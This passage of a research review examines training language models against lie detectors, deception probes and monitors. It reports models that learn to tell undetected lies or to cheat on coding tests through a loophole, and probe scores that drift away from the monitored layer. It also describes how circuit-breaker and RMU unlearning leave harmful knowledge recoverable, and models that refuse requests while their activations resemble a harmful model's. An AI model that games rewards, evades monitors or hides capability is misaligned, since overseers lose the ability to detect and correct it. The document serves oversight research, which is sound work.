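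The strength of the penalty for departing from the reference model also mattered. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a weak penalty led to undetected lies in around 90% of answers. As Cundy and Gleave strengthened the penalty, deception fell towards zero. In the cost model, the penalty raised b, because lies that fooled the detector were unlike anything the reference model would normally write. With the weakest penalties, the answers became formulaic. With a detector that caught about 90% of lies, the strength of the penalty made much less difference. Cundy and Gleave suggest that the data then contained too few undetected lies for the reward model to learn to score them highly.

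All of this evasion took place in the text, since the detector affected only the labels. In the evaluation, Cundy and Gleave had the original model process the trained model's answers and ran the detector on the original model's activations. Their detection scores therefore don't show whether the trained model's own activations had stopped revealing lies. The experiment satisfies all four premises if the blind set consists of texts, but it is not an example of relocation in activations. Many of the undetected lies also scored well above honest answers, so a lower threshold would have caught them but produced more false alarms.

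Wong and colleagues studied a similar incentive with ten runs per setting. They trained Qwen3-4B on coding problems with a loophole that lets a program pass without solving the problem. A program that passed earned 3.5 points, one that ran but failed earned 0.5, and a response lost 3 points if a monitor flagged it. Most runs still ended with the model cheating when the monitor was a probe trained on general examples of deception or a language model judge.

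For comparison, they simulated monitors by taking the true labels and flipping a random share of them. Such a monitor makes mistakes but has no blind set, since its chance of missing a cheat does not depend on how the model cheats. With a simulated monitor that is right 90% of the time, a cheat earns on average

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

An honest attempt succeeds about 35% of the time at the point when cheating usually takes off. Allowing for false alarms, it earns

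0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

Honest attempts therefore earn more reward. The simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy matched or outperformed real monitors of the same or higher accuracy, both at preventing cheating and at preserving performance. This is unusually direct evidence for the premise about blind sets, because it compares detectors with and without a pattern in their errors.

A held-out monitor is only a partial safeguard against this kind of evasion. In three of the runs with a language model as judge, the judge's accuracy fell by 43%. On the same responses, accuracy fell by between 30% and 34% for three other judges not used in training. Wong and colleagues caution that better judges or better prompts might not have these weaknesses.

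Their experiments also give some support to the premise about what a model gives up by not cheating. When they replaced hard problems with easier ones, the share of unmonitored runs that ended in cheating fell from 100% to 60%. A model that can solve more of the problems gives up less by not cheating.

### Shifts in the activations

Wehner and Fritz's fine-tuning experiment rewarded toxic text and penalized only what a frozen probe detected. This setup looks ideal for relocation, but the penalty barely changed toxicity. Ordinary fine-tuning raised toxicity from 22% to 38%, and fine-tuning with the penalty raised it to 35%. They tested each model on 100 prompts, so the difference is three responses, which could easily be chance. In a separate test with ten probes used in turn, toxicity was 37% with λ = 1 and still 34% with λ = 1,000.

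The probe in the loss ended with an AUROC of 0.942, compared with 0.974 after fine-tuning without a penalty. Retrained probes scored 0.973 when the loss included one probe and 0.957 when it included ten. The model stayed toxic, and probes could still detect its toxicity. Wehner and Fritz think that the penalty lowered the scores of both toxic and harmless text without changing their order much, in which case resetting the threshold would recover most of the lost detection performance.

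This result does not show that gradients through a probe are safe, because such a gradient quickly damaged the harmfulness probe in Fel and colleagues' runs. Wehner and Fritz's penalty scored a whole batch at once and may have been too coarse to force either outcome.

Wong and colleagues provide the clearest evidence on RL with a probe that reads the trained model's own activations. In runs with the deception probe, which gives scores from 0 to 1, the trained model's activations scored on average 0.24 lower than the original model's on the same text (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.37). The reward alone was enough to cause this drift.

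Fel and colleagues found that a probe used only as a reward kept almost all of its AUROC. This may be compatible with the drift that Wong and colleagues saw. Fel and colleagues' runs lasted 50 updates, while Wong and colleagues trained for 400 steps and saw the drift only after cheating had become common. AUROC also depends only on the order of the scores, so it can stay high while their level drifts.

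In Wong and colleagues' runs, the model first evaded the probe by writing cheats that the probe scored too low even on the original model's activations. The activations shifted later, so relocation can't explain how cheating became established, though the shift made the probe even less useful afterwards.

They also applied probes trained on the same data at other layers. The drift was largest at the monitored layer (22 of 36), smaller at layer 18, and absent at layer 9, while scores at layers 27 and 35 rose slightly. This is the closest result to relocation in these experiments, since the cheating continued and the score fell mainly near the penalized layer. It is fairly encouraging for an operator, because probes at other layers may keep working.

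But drift doesn't always mean the model is hiding something. In one run, Wong and colleagues set the probe's threshold low enough to flag about 60% of responses at the start. The model never started cheating, so all of these flags were false alarms. Over the run, the scores drifted down by about 0.2 until the probe flagged almost nothing, which made it more accurate on the training responses. A developer who saw only the falling scores could not have distinguished this from evasion. If the scores had fallen for all responses alike, the probe might also miss real cheating later.

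A more accurate probe did not prevent drift either. Wong and colleagues trained one on responses from three earlier runs in which the model had learned to cheat, and its AUROC was 0.98. When they repeated those three runs with the probe as a penalty, the model never learned to cheat and there was no drift. In seven runs with new random seeds, the probe still suppressed cheating, but the average drift was −0.32. The penalty can therefore change activations substantially even when it suppresses cheating.

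Models cheated less when the penalty was larger relative to the other rewards (a correlation of −0.65), but the probe's scores also drifted further downwards (a weaker correlation of −0.24). Under the most severe version, which doubled the penalty and applied it in proportion to the score, 40% of runs collapsed into responses with no real attempt at the problem.

Screening, which drops flagged responses from training, caused no drift in the probe runs, plausibly because it never compares a flagged response with an unflagged one, so training doesn't directly reward lower scores. Models still learned to cheat in ways the probe missed. Even screening with the true labels failed in four of ten runs. It removed every successful cheat, but left in responses that tampered with the tests and either also solved the problem or failed anyway. Training on those responses could reinforce the tampering.

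How a score enters the reward may matter as much as its size. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) computes a score for shortcut-taking from the activations and uses it to adjust each response's advantage, which measures how much better the response did than others to the same prompt. One version subtracts a penalty, and the other shrinks the advantage by a factor. Both substantially reduced cheating in Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters and restored coding performance. Shrinking worked better, because it mostly affects cheats that earn a high reward and doesn't affect responses that earn almost none. Shrinking might also weaken the incentive to avoid the detector, but showing this would require testing the detector as well as measuring the rate of cheating.

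Researchers have become less optimistic as they have run more tests. In an earlier benchmark, *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, the best interventions matched the performance of models trained without a loophole, with no significant increase in cheating, though results varied between runs. Wong and colleagues used ten runs per setting and added a third environment, and found no intervention that fully prevented cheating without some loss of performance. Combining screening with a lower threshold and easier questions reduced sycophancy in a medical chat task to about the level of models trained without the loophole, but it barely reduced invented facts in biographies, where the probe caught only about 30% of the fabrications that emerged during training.

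## What remains inside models after training with target losses

Target losses don't reward harmful answers, so they don't create the incentive that led Cundy and Gleave's models to evade a lie detector. Training with these losses might erase the harmful content, leave it in place but stop the model from using it (retention), or leave the harmful computation running in the loss's blind set (relocation). These outcomes should be distinguishable. After relocation, the model keeps giving harmful answers while old probes fail. After retention, the harmful answers stop, but a new probe or some further training can still recover the content, which neither can do after erasure.

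### The trace of a tripped circuit breaker

In the rerouted Llama-3-8B, the activations on a harmful answer change direction sharply starting at layer 10. Zou and colleagues saw no substantial change at layer 5, although the adapters begin at layer 0 and could have caused one. A probe trained before rerouting that reads such an early layer should therefore still work, if harmfulness is readable there. They also tried other prompts on Mistral-7B, and one activated the circuit breaker only after the model had started to write.

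The activations often grew longer too, and one kind of growth lowers the loss. Suppose the new activation is the old one plus a vector at right angles to it that is m times as long. Then

cos(h, h_orig) = 1/√(1 + m²)

With m = 10, the cosine is about 0.10, so the loss has fallen by 90% even though the sum still contains the original activation in full. The same vector could be added at every token, because in 4,096 dimensions a random direction is nearly perpendicular to almost any given activation (the typical cosine is about 0.016). A linear probe whose weight vector is perpendicular to the added vector would give exactly the same raw score as before. However, the next layer rescales the stream before using it, which shrinks the original part to about a tenth of its former size and could ruin the answer. Reaching a loss of exactly zero would also require subtracting from the original activation,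 but training can remove most of the loss without doing so.

This may explain the longer activations in rerouted models. If so, it would be a clear case of retention, and RMU models do something very similar.

If a probe can detect when a circuit breaker has tripped, as Zou and colleagues suggest, rerouting gives the operator a signal that the original model didn't provide. Measuring a representation's length takes less compute than measuring its cosine similarity to the original model's representation, which requires running the original model on the same text. But the signal shows only that the breaker has tripped, so it will miss any harmful answers that the breaker misses.

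### New probes on a rerouted model

There is little evidence from probes fitted after rerouting. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* describes one such test on Llama-3-8B. The researchers ran 2,400 examples each from the circuit breaker set and the retain set through the original and the rerouted model. They then trained a small neural network on each model's activations to predict which set a token came from. These probes classified 99.7% of held-out tokens correctly for the original model and 99.9% for the rerouted one.

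At face value, rerouting left harmfulness at least as readable as before. A plot of the activations along the two directions in which they varied most gives the same impression, with the two sets clearly separated in the rerouted model but hardly separated in the original.

The test was easy, however. The texts came from the sets that rerouting had trained on, so the model had already learned to treat the sets differently. The researchers split the data by token, and neighbouring tokens from the same answer could end up on both sides of the split. They also read the last layer of the original model but layer 20 of the rerouted one, so the two accuracies aren't strictly comparable. The probe did much worse on unfamiliar text. The researchers examined five conversations in which the rerouted model had given a harmful answer after several turns. The probe tended to classify fewer tokens of that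 answer as harmful when the model was given more of the earlier conversation. Probes on the original model showed the same trend, so rerouting neither caused nor fixed this weakness.

These accuracies are also hard to read as evidence of retention, because a probe of this kind recovers only whether the text is harmful, not what it is about. Suppose training moved the activation of every harmful token to the same point, far from all harmless ones. A new probe would then detect harm perfectly, even though the activations at that layer no longer distinguished text about fraud from text about bombs. High accuracy after training is useful to an operator who wants to detect harmful text, but it is compatible with both retention and erasure of the content.

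Training against a detector can leave the information it detects readable. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* penalizes activations that continually updated probes flag. Freshly trained probes detected harmfulness and dishonesty about as well after this training as before. The models' behaviour did change, and they rarely refused harmful requests, often answering as though the requests were innocent. For example, one model answered a question about how to make a bomb with a recipe for chicken fajitas. A harm signal that is readable after rerouting therefore doesn't prove that target losses preserve monitorability better than detector penalties do.

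Some drift would occur even without a safety loss. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) applies harmfulness probes from base models in four families to two kinds of successor, distilled reasoning models and instruction-tuned chat models. The direction for harmfulness rotated by up to 35 degrees, yet the old probes kept similar AUROCs. The cosine of 35 degrees is 0.82, so a probe along the old direction still picks up most of the signal. But a threshold set on one dataset didn't carry over to another, and on an independent set of prompts the probes flagged between 29% and 42% of the harmless ones that sounded harmful. An operator would have to recalibrate after ordinary training too, so a fair test of rerouting would compare it with an equally long run of ordinary fine-tuning.

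### What RMU covers up and what it removes

Arditi and Chughtai (2024) compared Zephyr-7B with its published RMU version, which was trained toward a random target. Their study, *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, was informal and took a few days. On hazardous prompts, the two models' activations diverged sharply at the layer where the loss applies, and the RMU model's activations became much longer there. The authors describe the method as doing nothing unless the context is hazardous, in which case it floods the residual stream with "junk" and the model writes gibberish.

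They found that intervening on the activations, without retraining, made the answers coherent again and recovered about 71% of the lost score on the hazardous biology questions and about 45% on the cybersecurity questions. Based on the accuracies in *The WMDP Benchmark*, that brings the model back to roughly 54% in biology and 35% in cybersecurity, compared with 63.7% and 44.0% before unlearning.

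Removing the junk recovered a good part of the knowledge, which was intact underneath, but another good part was still unavailable. Some of the restored answers were fluent but disagreed with the original model's. Arditi and Chughtai suggest that this deeper loss occurs because RMU changes what certain neurons write to the residual stream but not what makes them fire. Neurons that used to contribute to an answer about viruses would still respond to viruses, but would write junk instead of their old contribution. Preliminary experiments to check this were inconclusive.

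The title's "mostly shallow" describes the biology result better than the cybersecurity one, where more than half of the loss remained. The finding also covers only one pair of models. One of RMU's developers replied that their paper had mainly considered attackers who can fine-tune a model through a company's interface, and that the company can reapply the unlearning afterwards. Such attackers cannot access the activations.

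Prompts alone may not recover the remaining knowledge. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* compares eight unlearning methods on three model families and counts RMU among the robust ones. The models' written answers largely agreed with the probabilities they gave to the possible answers, so the format of their replies generally wasn't masking knowledge. This doesn't contradict Arditi and Chughtai, because someone with access to the activations can restore knowledge that a user limited to prompts may be unable to recover.

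### Information left in the weights

Activations aren't the only place to look. A model that no longer computes a fact when asked may still have it stored in its weights. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal in a way that covers this. Take a question that nobody could answer by guessing, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Let Y be the true answer, θ the weights of a model trained in a world where Y is true, and U the unlearning procedure. U has removed the fact if and only if

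I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information. In other words, the weights after unlearning would be no different, apart from chance variation in training, if the organization had been founded in the other year.

Nobody can compute this quantity for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it from below. They divide a set of unrelated facts into five parts, unlearn all of them, retrain the model on four parts and test it on the fifth. Since the facts are unrelated, retraining shouldn't teach the model anything about the fifth part. If accuracy there rises well above chance, the information must have been in the weights all along. Their measure is

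recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

For facts that the model had learned in pretraining, the rate was at least 88% for RMU and for two methods that train on the output, across historical dates, general knowledge and hazardous topics. The rate slightly overstates what remains, because it includes correct guesses. If the original model scores 60% on questions with four options, a rate of 88% means a score of about 53%, which is still 79% of the original's margin over chance.

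The retain loss doesn't seem to be why the information survives. Deeb and Roger also applied RMU so strongly that the model's accuracy on unrelated questions fell to 25%, and the dates were still largely recoverable. The limited scope of the edit may explain more. In Zephyr-7B, RMU changes the weights of three of the 32 layers, so whatever the other 29 store is unchanged. Activations below the edited layers are also identical to the original model's on every text, so any probe that reads them gives the same scores as before.

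Feng, Xu and colleagues warn in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* that some tests of this type put substantial new information into the model, so apparent recovery may be new learning. Deeb and Roger's design addresses much of this concern. They invented people with random birthdays and retrained a model that had never seen any of them, which reached only 31.2% accuracy on the held-out birthdays. When they first taught a model the birthdays and then applied unlearning, the two output-based methods had recovery rates below 35%. Accuracy was therefore also below 35%, barely better than for the model that had never seen the birthdays. This shows that the test can detect removal, yet RMU's recovery rate stayed high on the same birthdays. The contrast is fairly strong evidence that pushing activations towards a target, at least as RMU does it, leaves stored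 facts in place.

Their paper also reports that probes retrained on RMU models fail to reach high accuracy on the unlearned questions, although the models still hold the answers. A probe reads only what the model computes on a given text, and RMU stops the model from computing the answers. An operator who fits a new probe and finds nothing would therefore be wrong to conclude that the knowledge is gone.

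Removing more may require changing the network's early layers. Representation noising protected models only when it could change those layers, but even then the protection could be undone. Deeb and Roger tested a model supplied by Rosati and colleagues, using a wider search for good training settings than before, and recovered accuracy as high as they got by fine-tuning the original model.

They did not test circuit breakers. The closest evidence on those comes from O'Brien and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text undid the safeguard. That text is unlikely to have taught the models to comply with harmful requests from scratch, so they presumably had the ability already. This is again retention rather than relocation, because until somebody intervenes, the rerouted and unlearned models mostly don't produce the harmful content, even in disguised form.

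### Activations, probe scores and behaviour can disagree

It would be convenient if a probe could at least certify that a model is far from harmful behaviour. Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026), in *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, built models for which it can't. They started from three small open models that refuse harmful requests, and fine-tuned a second copy of each to comply. They then trained a third copy, which they call dissociated, to go on refusing while its activations moved towards those of the harmful copy. The term that moved them is a target loss:

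L_match = ‖(h − h_harm)/σ‖²

where h_harm is the harmful copy's activation at the last token of the request and σ rescales each entry by its usual spread. Other terms kept the outputs close to the base model's, and two more rewarded compliance when a small fixed vector shifted the activations.

They compared each dissociated model with its base. In the table, the base model's figure comes first.

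| Measurement | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers to direct requests | 0%, 0% | 2%, 0% | 13%, 5% |
| AUROC of a fixed probe | about 1.0 for both | about 1.0 for both | about 1.0 for both |
| Harmful answers under a small targeted perturbation | 3%, 54% | 9%, 86% | 48%, 82% |
| Harmful answers when the base model receives these middle-layer activations | 0%, 17% | 2%, 55% | 13%, 43% |

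The perturbation was 6% of the typical length of an activation. The test searched for a harmful direction from scratch instead of reusing the vector from training. Random perturbations of the same size produced harmful answers at most 12% of the time, so these models weren't just fragile to perturbations in general.

Jiang and colleagues fitted the probe on the base model to tell refusals from compliant answers, using activations averaged over the answer. Nobody had trained the dissociated models against it, and it still separated the two kinds of answer almost perfectly on the dissociated model. But the model's own answers were refusals, so in a sense the probe was right not to flag them. The displaced activations were at the end of the request, which the probe didn't cover. On a scale where the base model is at 0 and the harmful copy at 1, the dissociated models were at 0.98 or 0.99 in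 the middle layers, even on requests they went on to refuse. By the last layer they were back to between 0.10 and 0.41.

A one-dimensional toy example shows how the three measurements can disagree. Suppose a model complies when its activation exceeds a threshold. The base model has an activation of 0 and a threshold of 0.5. The dissociated model has an activation of 0.99, but its later layers have learned a threshold of 1.05, so both models refuse. Adding 0.1 to the activation makes the dissociated model comply but not the base model. If the base model receives the dissociated model's activation, it complies because 0.99 exceeds 0.5. The last row of the table shows the same result for real models.

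Geometry alone therefore doesn't determine behaviour, since later layers can learn to refuse from an activation that would make another model comply. A good probe score also doesn't show how large a change would be needed to alter the behaviour. A developer who still had the base model might have detected these models by comparing their activations with the base model's at the end of the request, where the shift was as large as the distance between the safe and the harmful model.

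Jiang and colleagues present this as an existence proof, and it shouldn't be read as more than that. Their objective rewarded harmful answers under perturbation, so they trained for the vulnerability, almost the reverse of latent adversarial training. They also trained all the terms together, with the smallest weight on the target loss, so the result doesn't show that moving activations towards a target is enough to make a model fragile.

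Similar tests on five published models used 60 harmful requests per model. Of the four safety-trained models, only Qwen2.5-7B showed a clear weakness to a targeted push, complying with 16 requests compared with 8 under a random push. The rerouted Llama-3-8B complied with none in any test. However, the original Llama-3-8B complied with at most 8% under a targeted push, so rerouting had little room to improve on it, and zero out of 60 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. Garbled answers also don't count as compliance, so the rerouted model could score zero even if its weights still contained harmful knowledge.
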